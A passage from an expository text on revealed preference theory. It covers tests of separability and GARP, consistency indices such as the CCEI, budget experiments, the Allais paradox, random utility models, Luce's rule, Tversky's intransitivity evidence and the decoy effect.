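Gauthier and colleagues (2024) avoid the hard search by accepting a small chance of error. They estimate a demand function from the purchases and measure how far its slopes are from satisfying a condition. Weak separability requires that a compensated rise in the price of shoes change purchases of bread and milk in proportion to how those purchases respond to income. If the estimate violates this condition by more than its margin of error, they reject separability. The test takes a manageable amount of computing, and with enough data they can make the chance of a wrong verdict as small as they like.

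Gauthier and colleagues (2026) study what an observer learns when a shopper's purchases pass an exact test of separability. A shopper who isn't maximizing a separable utility function might pass simply because the observer has seen too few of her purchases. But with enough purchases at random prices, every smooth demand function that fits them is probably within ε of hers. So if hers is more than ε away from every separable demand function, probably none of those will fit, and the test will reject. Gauthier and colleagues can therefore calculate how many purchases are enough to detect a departure of a given size with a given probability. Passing the test with that many purchases is evidence that the shopper's demand is at least close to separable.

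They also simulated shoppers with four goods whose demand departed slightly from utility maximization, and counted how many purchases each test required to detect 90% of these shoppers. Tests of utility maximization in general, and of the necessary conditions for weak separability, required many purchases. A test of expected utility required far fewer, as did a test of homotheticity, the assumption that a shopper with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems as mainly existence results, because using the bounds requires knowing how fast demand can change and how prices vary.

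### When the assumption is false

Suppose a diner likes red wine with steak and white wine with fish. An observer who assumes additive separability and has seen her order red wine with steak a hundred times will confidently predict that she will also order red wine with fish. Observing more of her steak dinners won't correct this mistake, but seeing which wine she orders with fish, even once, could.

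False assumptions about gambles can be harder to notice, because the results look exact. Ben strictly preferred tea for certain to an 80% chance of coffee, but strictly preferred a 20% chance of coffee to a 25% chance of tea. Suppose he would give up the certain tea only for a chance of coffee above 85%. Ten gambles would put the utility of tea between 0.849 and 0.851. The observer would then wrongly predict that Ben would take the 25% chance of tea, worth about 0.21, over the 20% chance of coffee, worth 0.20. If the observer had measured the utility of tea with gambles like the second pair, the result would have been below 0.8 and just as exact. Either set of gambles would look fine by itself, but comparing the two results would reveal the problem.

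If an observer's assumptions rule out the true preference, more data will not correct the mistake. The estimate settles on the permitted preference that fits best, and the range of uncertainty shrinks around it. A more flexible theory might include the true preference, but it takes more data to learn, and with too little data it may predict worse than a simple theory that is slightly wrong.

A theory may fit badly because its assumption is wrong or because the agent chose inconsistently. Chambers and colleagues cite a method by Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) that separates the two for purchases. It measures how far the choices are from fitting any utility function, and attributes the rest of the misfit to the formula the economist assumed. But this works only if inconsistency would show up in the data. In Crawford and Tian's simulation, 99.96% of random purchases passed GARP, so the method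 would attribute nearly all of the misfit to the formula even if the shopper had chosen at random.

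## How consistent people are, and how well utility models predict them

One careless choice out of fifty can be enough to violate GARP, which forbids cycles of revealed preference. Economists therefore measure how badly someone's choices violate it, as well as whether they do. Consistency is different from how well a utility model predicts someone's choices, because an inconsistent person can still be easy to predict.

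### Scoring inconsistency

The most widely used measure of consistency is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It is the largest fraction by which we can multiply all of a shopper's budgets so that her choices don't violate GARP. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

The shopper who bought (2, 5) and then (5, 2) spent $12 each time, when the other bundle would have cost $9. If we scale both budgets to 90%, she has $10.80, still more than the other bundle costs, so the contradiction remains. At 75% she has exactly $9, so we can conclude only that each bundle is at least as good as the other, which is possible if she is indifferent. Her CCEI is therefore 0.75. The shopper who contradicted herself over three goods scores 0.9, because each time she spent $10 and passed up a bundle that cost $9.

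In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) interpret the CCEI as a measure of waste. If (2, 5) and (5, 2) are equally good for the shopper, she spent $12 when $9 would have bought a bundle just as good, so she wasted 25% of her money. A CCEI of 0.75 means that some utility function fits her choices if we allow her to overlook better bundles that would have cost at least 75% of what she spent.

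A single violation can determine the score for a long record, because the CCEI depends only on the worst one. Within a cycle, however, the score depends on the smallest saving. If the shopper had passed up a saving of $3 on the first trip but only $1 on the second, scaling her budgets to just under 11/12 would break the cycle by making the other bundle unaffordable on the second trip. She would therefore score about 0.92.

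Two other indices are less sensitive to a single bad choice. The Houtman–Maks index is the size of the largest subset of a person's choices that satisfies GARP, so someone who makes one bad mistake in fifty choices gets 49 out of 50. However, many negligible violations can lower it, as Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*. Varian proposed an index that scales each budget separately, but Dembo and colleagues found it too slow to compute for their data.

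*Relaxed Optimization* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) proposes an index of how far a shopper's choices are from meeting the conditions for a best bundle. For example, if she buys some of both bread and milk, the rate at which she would trade one for the other should equal the ratio of their prices. The index also works when taxes or discounts bend the budget line, but Dembo and colleagues note that it applies only if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. The CCEI does not need that assumption.

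Varian argued that when a utility function mispredicts a shopper's purchases, the size of the error may have little to do with its economic importance. Someone who barely distinguishes between two brands of milk may buy one when the model predicts the other. The prediction is completely wrong, but her choice leaves her almost as well off as the predicted one would have.

Caradonna (2023), in *Preference Regression*, proposes measuring errors in utility instead. In the simplest case, an experimenter asks how much money would make up for getting the worse of two options. Suppose Ana says that coffee is worth 50 cents more to her than tea, tea 40 cents more than water, and coffee $1.20 more than water. Her first two answers imply that coffee is worth 90 cents more than water, which is 30 cents less than she said. The closest consistent answers, by least squares, are 60 cents, 50 cents and $1.10.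 These estimate the differences in her utilities, and their distance from her actual answers measures her inconsistency. The method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to her. Caradonna extends it to other kinds of preference by replacing money with another form of compensation, such as a chance of winning the best prize.

### Random choosers

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on each of two trips. A loaf costs $1 and a litre $2 on the first trip, and the prices are swapped on the second. She can violate GARP only if she buys at most four loaves on the first trip and at most four litres on the second. If she picks a random point on each budget line, each of these has a probability of 1/3, and both happen with a probability of 1/9. She therefore passes eight times out of nine without having any preferences.

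In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed using random choosers like this one as a benchmark. The *power* of a test is the share of random choosers it catches. Power is low when there are few choices or the budget lines rarely cross. If only the shopper's income changes and prices don't, she cannot violate GARP as long as she spends all her money. When Nitsch and colleagues simulated random choosers by resampling their subjects' choices, a test with 20 choices caught 91.8% of them, and one with 40 caught more than 99.9%. In Crawford and Tian's simulation of ten purchases of 24 goods, the test would catch about one in 2,500.

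Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, test the null hypothesis that a consumer chooses at random, and reject it only if there is enough evidence that she approximately maximizes utility. The usual null hypothesis is that she maximizes utility, so a weak test favours the theory. Under their test, a short or uninformative record supports neither hypothesis.

### Budget experiments

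Experimenters can give their subjects many budgets that cross. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) reports an experiment in which 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch households divided points between two accounts. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and the subject got only the points in that account. Points were cheaper in the first account under some budgets and in the second under others. Each subject made 25 choices, and the experimenters paid out one of them at random, at €0.25 a point.

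The average CCEI in the Dutch panel was 0.881. In an earlier, similar experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices each, which is a stricter test. In the Dutch panel, people with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than people with low incomes, and the young scored 5.1 points higher than the old. Men scored about 2.5 points higher than women, and the difference between more and less educated people was about the same. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) scored children, and other studies have scored people deciding how much money to give away.

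A perfect CCEI doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Someone who always puts all her points in the first account scores 1, because a utility function that counts only those points explains her choices. But when points in the second account are cheaper, she could have had more points, with the same chance of winning them, by putting everything in the second account. Her choices therefore violate first-order stochastic dominance.

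Choi and colleagues test whether people treat two equally likely accounts alike by adding the mirror image of each choice to the data. Because the accounts are equally likely to pay, 10 points in the first and 40 in the second is the same gamble as 40 in the first and 10 in the second. Someone who cares only about her winnings should therefore make the mirrored choice when the experimenter swaps the prices. Adding the mirrored choices lowered the average consistency score from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 2.5% of subjects nearly always put everything in the same account, so most of the drop came from less extreme behaviour.

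Choi and colleagues also compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of the person who mostly handled each household's finances. In their main estimate, which covered 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth among households with similar income, education and family structure. Other versions ranged from 15% to 19%, and controlling for income in earlier years barely changed the result. They conclude that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions that also matters outside the laboratory. However, the result is a correlation, and it was only marginally significant when they used wealth in euros instead of its logarithm.

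### Whether the scores are stable

If the CCEI measures an ability, people should get similar scores when they take the test again. Nitsch and colleagues checked this with their own experiments and five published data sets, which together covered more than 1,600 people. They calculated *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than error. By the convention they follow, reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, and good from 0.75.

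In one experiment, 148 people made two sets of 40 choices about dividing money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. The reliability of the CCEI was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen displayed the choices. Across displays, it was about 0.4. For 97 people who came back five months later, it was 0.51, so the gap made little difference. Nitsch and colleagues also compared two halves of each subject's choices in the earlier budget experiments and found a reliability of 0.50 for the Dutch panel and 0.26 for the Berkeley subjects.

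In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, CCEI scores from two parts of the same experiment had a correlation of about zero. The correlation was higher for the Houtman–Maks index, perhaps because one bad choice affects that index less, but it was still poor, at 0.30.

Reliability can be low even when people choose consistently. If everyone scored about 0.95 and moved up or down by 0.01 on each test, reliability would be close to zero, because there would be no lasting differences between people. Nitsch and colleagues think something like this explains their results. Most of their subjects were highly consistent, and each person's scores varied little on tests with at least 20 choices. The group's average score predicted a person's next score about twice as well as that person's previous score did. Letting people revise some of their choices did not make their scores higher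 or more reliable, so careless clicks are probably not the main cause.

Random error in CCEI scores would normally hide a link with wealth rather than create one, so the scores' low reliability is no reason to dismiss the Dutch result. But low reliability does make an estimate from a single sample less certain, and it makes the CCEI a poor tool for judging how well a particular person makes decisions.

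### The Allais paradox

GARP allows any stable ranking of gambles, but expected utility allows far fewer. The best-known evidence against expected utility comes from Maurice Allais, a French economist who published it in 1953. In his example, as economists usually present it, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and chooses between gambles A and B, and then between C and D:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
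|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance seem almost the same and $5 million is much more than $1 million. But tickets 1 to 89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. Under the independence axiom, outcomes that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who takes A should take C.

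If winning $0 has a utility of 0, choosing A over B requires 0.11u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10u($5 million), and choosing D over C requires it to be smaller, so no utilities for the three amounts can satisfy both. Ben's choices between tea and coffee are another version of the paradox, because he took the certain tea but gambled once both options were risky.

Whether this is a mistake is debatable. In 1952 Allais put questions of this kind to Leonard Savage, whose own theory of expected utility contains a similar axiom. Savage's answers violated it, but on reflection he decided he had been wrong and changed them. His revised answers show how he believed he should choose, but his first answers are just as relevant for predicting behaviour.

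Economists responded with theories that drop independence but keep complete and transitive preferences and stochastic dominance. In *rank-dependent utility*, an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the gamble's possible outcomes. If the worst outcome gets extra weight when it is unlikely, the 1% chance of nothing makes B much less attractive than A. Raising the chance of nothing from 89% in C to 90% in D makes little difference, so the same person can prefer D. In *disappointment aversion*, outcomes worse than the gamble as a whole get extra weight.

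### Testing all the axioms together

Experiments like Allais's usually offer a few choices designed to expose violations of independence, and assume the other axioms hold. Dembo and colleagues tested all the axioms together. Their 168 subjects, students at Berkeley and UCLA, divided their budgets among three assets, each tied to one of three equally likely events. An asset paid one token per unit if its event occurred and nothing otherwise. Each subject made 50 choices at different prices, and the experimenters paid out one of those choices, picked at random.

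Some subjects followed an obvious rule. One always bought nearly equal amounts of all three assets, like someone who will not accept any risk. Another put almost everything into the cheapest asset, as someone who cared only about the average payoff would. A third spent about the same on each asset, which maximizes expected utility if utility is the logarithm of the payoff. A fourth often bought equal amounts of two assets and a different amount of the third, which rank-dependent utility can explain but expected utility cannot. Most subjects' choices showed much less clear patterns.

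Dembo and colleagues gave each subject three scores. The first, the ordinary CCEI, allows any utility function on which more is better. The other two use the same method of shrinking budgets, but one requires the utility function to respect stochastic dominance and the other requires the expected utility form. Adding requirements can't raise a score.

To calculate the expected utility score, the observer has to compare each choice with every alternative in its budget. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) shows how to reduce this to a finite list of linear inequalities, as in Afriat's theorem. Suppose there are two assets, and a subject chooses (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets. The observer takes the payoffs in these bundles (1, 2, 3, 4 and 6), adds 0, and makes a grid of the 36 bundles that contain only these six amounts. If increasing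 utilities for the six amounts make each chosen bundle at least as good as every affordable bundle on the grid, then some expected utility function also explains the choices from the full budgets.

| Requirement | Median score | Subjects scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Any utility function on which more is better | 0.968 | 63.1% |
| A utility function that respects stochastic dominance | 0.898 | 28.0% |
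| Expected utility | 0.874 | 16.1% |

Only 27 of the 168 subjects (16.1%) were perfectly consistent with some utility function. None was perfectly consistent with a utility function that respects stochastic dominance, so none was perfectly consistent with expected utility either.

Most of the inconsistency appears before expected utility is required, so independence is not the main problem. With a threshold of 0.95, 72% of subjects fail once dominance is required, while only about 12% pass that test and then fail expected utility. For 143 subjects, the dominance score was further below a perfect score than the expected utility score was below the dominance score. For 65 subjects, requiring expected utility did not lower the score any further.

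Rank-dependent utility and its rivals all respect stochastic dominance, so none of them can score higher than a general theory that respects it. Their median score in this experiment could be at most 0.898, compared with 0.874 for expected utility. Dembo and colleagues therefore attribute departures from expected utility more to failures of ordering (completeness and transitivity) and monotonicity (respect for dominance) than to failures of independence. The medians suggest that violations of dominance account for most of these departures. The typical subject came close to satisfying GARP, but sometimes bought more of the expensive asset than of the cheaper one when both were equally likely to pay out.

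Giving up only transitivity would not do much to explain the GARP violations. Theories with complete but intransitive preferences, including a version of regret theory, can explain longer cycles of revealed preference but not direct reversals between two bundles, and every subject who violated GARP made at least one direct reversal.

The small gap between the last two scores might mean that the experiment was bad at detecting violations of expected utility. To check this, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but never violated dominance. Just over 20% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility, compared with more than 80% in an experiment with two assets, so the third asset made the test much stronger. The real subjects were also closer to expected utility than simulated subjects with similar dominance scores. Among those with dominance scores above 0.95, the dominance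 gap was the larger of the two gaps for 65.5% of the real subjects but only 4.2% of the simulated ones. At much lower dominance scores, it was larger for nearly everyone, real or simulated, so the comparison is of little use there.

Experiments with two assets had already suggested that expected utility fits people's choices fairly well. Polisson and colleagues found that around half the subjects who passed GARP, with a reasonable allowance for error, were also consistent with expected utility. Disappointment aversion explained hardly any of the others, but there was some evidence that rank-dependent utility explained a significant share.

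These results don't rule out the Allais paradox. Dembo and colleagues used three equally likely events, so every probability was a multiple of one third, and they never tested how people treat a 1% chance. They cite Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), who reviewed 81 experiments, call the paradox fragile, and find it mostly where probabilities are small or where the prizes are large and hypothetical. Assuming independence may therefore cause serious errors in predicting who buys lottery tickets, but only minor ones in predicting how the same people divide their savings.

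### Predicting choices

A theory can fail a strict test and still predict well. Fudenberg and colleagues proposed two measures for judging predictions, which Dembo and colleagues describe. One is *completeness*, the share of the predictable variation in choices that a model captures. Suppose a crude guess about how many tokens someone will put in an asset is wrong by 10 on average, and the best possible prediction is wrong by 4. A model that is wrong by 5 removes 5 of the 6 tokens of error that can be removed, so its completeness is 5/6, or about 83%.

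A model might be complete just because it can fit anything. *Restrictiveness* measures how badly a model fits made-up data. A model that fits any data perfectly has a restrictiveness of zero, so its success with real choices is no evidence that it describes people correctly. Restrictiveness is similar to test power, but it applies to a model's predictions instead of a yes-or-no test.

Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay calculated completeness and restrictiveness for the budget experiments, using standard formulas for the utility functions. For choices among three assets, average completeness was 85.1% for expected utility and 85.2% for the models that drop independence, so dropping it barely improved the predictions. With two assets, completeness was slightly higher, but restrictiveness fell from 48.1% to 18.6% for expected utility and from 47.5% to 16.6% for the other models. A good fit to choices between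 two assets is therefore weaker evidence for a model than a good fit to choices among three.

Expected utility can capture 85% of the predictable variation even though only 16.1% of subjects scored above 0.95 for it, because the CCEI depends on the worst violation and completeness depends on the average error. Someone who nearly always divides her money equally among the assets but occasionally makes a bad slip can have a low CCEI, yet we could predict almost all her choices. The 85% also excludes variation that no model could predict, such as the slips.

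People can be perfectly predictable and still make inconsistent choices. An investor with $12 who always spends all of it on the more expensive of two assets buys (0, 6) at prices (1, 2) and (6, 0) at prices (2, 1). Each time, the bundle she bought at the other prices would have cost only $6, so she violates GARP and has a CCEI of 0.5. An observer who noticed her rule would still predict every choice. A high CCEI also doesn't guarantee predictability. If a shopper's budgets never cross, she can choose at random and have a CCEI of 1, but her past choices won't help predict her next one.

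Choi and colleagues point out that someone may satisfy GARP because she finds the task complicated and follows a simple rule, in which case the ranking her choices reveal may not be her true one. A subject who always splits her tokens equally looks extremely averse to risk, but perhaps she only wants to finish quickly. Either way, a utility function fitted to her choices will predict more choices of the same kind, but it may fail when she chooses an insurance policy, where the rule doesn't apply.

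A measure of people's preferences can be stable over time without being useful for predicting their decisions outside the task that produced it. *Measuring time and risk preferences* found that people's attitudes to risk and willingness to wait for money were remarkably stable over time. These preferences correlated well with the financial decisions that people reported, but hardly at all with their decisions in most other areas. *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* found that people's scores also changed little over a month, but did not predict behaviour related to self-control.

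Utility models predict best when an observer has many choices from one person and wants to predict similar choices in the same setting. They are less reliable when probabilities are small, when the new decision is of a different kind, or when people overlook options that are plainly better. Dembo and colleagues suggest two ways to model this last behaviour. A person's preferences might depend on a reference point that changes with the budget, such as the safest portfolio she could buy. Alternatively, she might have stable preferences but compare only some of the options. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021) use the second idea to explain how households choose insurance deductibles, partly because many households pick policies that are worse than others on offer. An observer who uses such a model has to infer which options people considered as well as their preferences.

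## When the same person chooses differently on different occasions

People who face the same two options many times often don't choose the same one every time, so an observer can record only how often they choose each. Suppose Ana chooses coffee over tea on 80% of mornings. She may always prefer coffee but choose tea by mistake on the other 20%, or she may prefer tea on those mornings. The Kemeny estimator, which picks the preference that conflicts with the fewest choices, would treat her choices of tea as mistakes.

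Which explanation we accept can change our verdict on whether someone is consistent. In *Transitivity of preferences*, the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a student, Jim, who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two places to meet. Two times out of three, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. If she had one fixed preference and usually followed it, that preference would go round in a circle. But she simply picks whichever place is closer to where she is teaching that day:

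| Day | Closest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Her ranking is transitive every day. Another student's adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce these choices, even though he looks more consistent than she does. If his ranking were always transitive, he would rank the alumni centre above the library and the library above the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, so he would choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, not 70%.

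### Random utility and the regularity condition

In a *random utility model*, the agent draws a utility function from a fixed distribution on each occasion and chooses the option that maximizes it. The probability that she chooses an option from a menu is the probability that the function she draws gives that option the highest utility. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits this definition to Block and Marschak (1960). With finitely many options and no ties, the choice probabilities depend only on the probability of each ranking of the options.

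The definition covers both an agent whose tastes change and an agent with fixed utilities who misjudges each option by a random amount, so an observer who finds that the model fits Ana still doesn't know why her choices vary. The same mathematics describes a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking and 80% prefer coffee.

In every random utility model, adding an option to a menu never raises the probability that the agent chooses an option already there. This is called the regularity condition. On any morning when coffee is Ana's favourite of coffee, tea and water, it is also her favourite of coffee and tea, so she must choose coffee from the shorter menu at least as often as from the longer one.

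But choices can satisfy the regularity condition without fitting any random utility model. Suppose someone chooses among coffee, tea, water and lemonade as follows:

- From any two drinks, she chooses each half the time.
- From coffee and any two others, she chooses coffee half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.
- From tea, water and lemonade, she chooses each a third of the time.
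- From all four, she chooses each a quarter of the time.

She never chooses a drink more often when the menu gets longer, but her choices still can't come from a ranking that varies between occasions. She ranks coffee above tea half the time, and she ranks it above both tea and water half the time. So whenever she ranks coffee above tea, she must also rank it above water and, by the same reasoning, above lemonade. She should therefore choose coffee from all four drinks half the time, but she chooses it only a quarter of the time.

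The regularity condition compares two menus only when one contains the other. Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2004), in *‘Regular’ Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference*, study a condition that also covers menus that merely overlap. Suppose a diner offered soup, salad and pie chooses soup 30% of the time and pie 10% of the time. If the restaurant replaces pie with fish, the axiom allows her to choose soup at most 40% of the time, because the only new soup orders should come from occasions when she would have had pie. In symbols, for any menus A and B and any group of options C that belongs to both,

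P(C from B) − P(C from A) ≤ P(an option in A but not in B, from A).

The stochastic axiom implies the regularity condition, and Dasgupta and Pattanaik prove that the two are equivalent if the observer sees choices from every possible menu. When some menus are missing, as they usually are with budgets, choices can satisfy the regularity condition but violate the axiom. The shopper who bought (2, 5) and then (5, 2) satisfies the regularity condition because neither of her budgets contains the other. She violates the axiom because the probability that she bought (5, 2) rose from 0 to 100% even though the bundle she had bought before was still affordable.

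### Luce's rule

To get a utility function out of choice frequencies, economists often assume a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The probability of choosing x from a menu is

P(x) = e^u(x) / (the sum of e^u(y) over every option y on the menu).

If Ana chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time, e^u(coffee) must be four times e^u(tea), so the difference in utility is ln 4, or about 1.39. Adding the same constant to all the utilities leaves the predicted 80% unchanged, but doubling them raises it to 94%. Choices among sure options therefore reveal the sizes of differences in utility, whereas they would reveal only an order if people never varied their choices.

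The assumption about randomness sets the unit of utility. If Ben chooses coffee over tea 60% of the time, the difference in utility between the two drinks is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, for him. He may care less than Ana about which drink he gets, or he may just choose less carefully.

Luce's rule describes an agent who adds independent random errors to fixed utilities and picks the highest total, if the errors have a skewed bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It is therefore a random utility model, but a very restrictive one. Suppose Ana also chooses tea over water 80% of the time. How often she should choose coffee over water depends on what the observer assumes:

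| Assumption | Coffee over water |
|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 94% |
| Fixed utilities with independent, equally large normal errors | 95% |
| Any random utility model | 60% to 100% |
| A fixed transitive preference that she follows more than half the time | More than 50% |

According to Luce's rule, the odds of choosing one option over another never depend on what else is on the menu, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose Ana wants coffee on half of all days and tea on the other half, and her café adds a second tea just like the first. She will still choose coffee half the time and split the other days between the two teas, but Luce's rule predicts that she will choose each drink a third of the time. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* reports that the psychologist Amos Tversky demonstrated such shifts in the odds in the 1970s. These shifts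 are evidence against Luce's rule but not against random utility.

### Different preferences with the same frequencies

Without an assumption like Luce's, even a complete record of choice frequencies may not identify how often the agent has each ranking. Consider two people choosing among options a, b, c and d:

- Half the time, the first person ranks them abcd from best to worst, and half the time badc.
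- Half the time, the second person ranks them abdc, and half the time bacd.

Two people choose among four options, a, b, c and d, and each person's ranking changes between occasions. Both always choose a or b when either is available. Each prefers a to b half the time and c to d half the time, so they have the same choice frequencies on every menu. But the first person prefers c to d exactly when she prefers a to b, while the second prefers c to d exactly when he prefers b to a. An observer could tell them apart by seeing a person choose between a and b and also between c and d on the same occasion, before the ranking changes.

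Gambles can also help if the agent maximizes expected utility. Suppose coffee always has utility 1 for Ana and water 0, but the utility of tea changes from day to day. If on 60% of days she chooses tea over a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, the utility of tea is above 0.7 on 60% of days. By varying the chance of coffee, the observer can find the whole distribution of tea's utility. With more prizes, the observer can use other gambles to find the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities. Together these distributions show how the utilities vary with one another, which was missing from the example with a, b, c and d. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices between gambles identify the distribution of expected utility preferences.

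Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, asks whether choice frequencies still identify the distribution of an agent's preferences when those preferences violate the independence axiom. Choices between similar gambles reveal how often the agent trades off the chances of different prizes at each possible rate. Under expected utility, an agent with a given ranking has the same rates everywhere, so choices near one gamble are enough. Under other theories, her rates can change from one gamble to another, and the observer has to work out which rates at one gamble go with which rates at the next. Lin proves that this is possible for disappointment aversion, which adds only one number to expected utility. For weighted expected utility, in which each prize has a weight as well as a utility, the distribution is identified with three prizes but not with four or more.

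An observer can sometimes make predictions without identifying the distribution. Bhattacharya (2019), in *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models*, considers people with different tastes who each decide whether to buy a product. If they maximize utility, the share who buy can't rise when the price rises. It also can't rise when the price and everyone's income go up by the same amount, because buyers would have as much money left as before, while people who didn't buy would have more. Given some technical assumptions, any data that meet these two conditions could have come from people who maximize utility. The conditions also limit how many people would buy at prices nobody has observed. But any data that meet them also fit a population whose members differ in only one number, so an observer can't tell from the data how varied people's tastes are.

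### Testing transitivity when choices vary

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reports the most influential evidence that people have intransitive preferences. Tversky used five gambles, which ranged in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances as slices of a disc, without numbers. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the slices differed only slightly, but the better chance when they differed a lot. Someone who did this would prefer each gamble to the next, but prefer the last gamble to the first.

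He gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and invited back the eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80%, and the fourth over the fifth 85%. But he chose the first over the fifth only 15% of the time.

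Tversky tested *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, and he found the violations statistically significant for five of them.

Jim's adviser violates weak stochastic transitivity too, although her ranking is transitive every day. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. If so, any three options must satisfy the *triangle inequality*

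P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Jim's adviser satisfies the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The other student's adviser satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the triangle inequality, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. For choices between pairs of up to five options, satisfying all the triangle inequalities is also sufficient for some mixture of strict rankings to fit. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026), which applies such conditions to language models, notes that weak stochastic transitivity does not imply the triangle inequalities, or vice versa.

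When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, six of the eight students violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one student's violations were statistically significant. The student described above violated six of the 20 inequalities, but the violations were small enough that chance could explain them (p = 0.34).

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected for intransitivity. The students chose among updated versions of Tversky's gambles, gambles with equal average payoffs, and gambles for prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student compared every pair in each set 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Only two of the 54 data sets, both from the same student, violated the inequalities at the 5% significance level, and chance alone could easily produce two. The test was fairly sensitive,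 rejecting 76.6% of simulated data sets whose true choice probabilities broke the inequalities.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, replies that frequencies can hide cycles. Suppose someone makes all three comparisons among A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she chooses the reverse. Her choices are intransitive in every round, but her frequencies satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98. They are also almost the same as those of Jim's adviser. An observer who recorded which choices she made in the same round would see the difference.

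The test by Regenwetter and colleagues also assumes that each choice is independent of the others. Birnbaum checked their data and found that 15 of the 18 students chose more similarly in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. This suggests that their preferences drifted during the experiment or stayed the same for several rounds at a time.

Birnbaum prefers a model in which people keep the same preferences throughout a round but make random errors. If a person answers the same question twice in a round, we can estimate her error rate from how often she reverses her choice. If that rate is e, she reverses her choice with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Errors can also explain why people occasionally choose an obviously worse gamble, which no mixture of sensible preferences can.

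Despite these objections, Birnbaum agrees that there is little evidence for the kind of intransitivity Tversky reported. In an earlier experiment using the error model, he and a colleague estimated that only about 1% of participants were truly intransitive over the three gambles they examined. Other researchers put more weight on the cycles. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* describes a review of six replications of Tversky's experiment, in which many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways.

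Preferences can also be unusually changeable yet still transitive. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to part of the frontal lobe compared each pair of items 15 times. Their choices were unstable but fitted a mixture of transitive rankings.

### The decoy effect

All random utility models, with or without errors, imply the regularity condition, so evidence against the condition is evidence against all of them. Huber, Payne and Puto reported such evidence in 1982. Participants chose between two products, each better than the other in one respect. The experimenters then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one product, the target, but not clearly worse than the other. Hardly anyone chose the decoy, but more people chose the target when the decoy was available.

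In a later example by Simonson and Tversky, which *Deviations of rational choice* describes, one group chose between $6 and a nice pen, while another could also choose a plain pen:

| Option | Without the plain pen | With the plain pen |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 64% | 52% |
| Nice pen | 36% | 46% |
| Plain pen | – | 2% |

If the two groups had similar tastes, no random utility model can explain the increase from 36% to 46%, because anyone who likes the nice pen best of the three options must also prefer it to the money. An observer could avoid this conclusion by counting the nice pen as a different option when there is a plain one beside it, but this would weaken prediction in the same way as with the dinner guest's apples.

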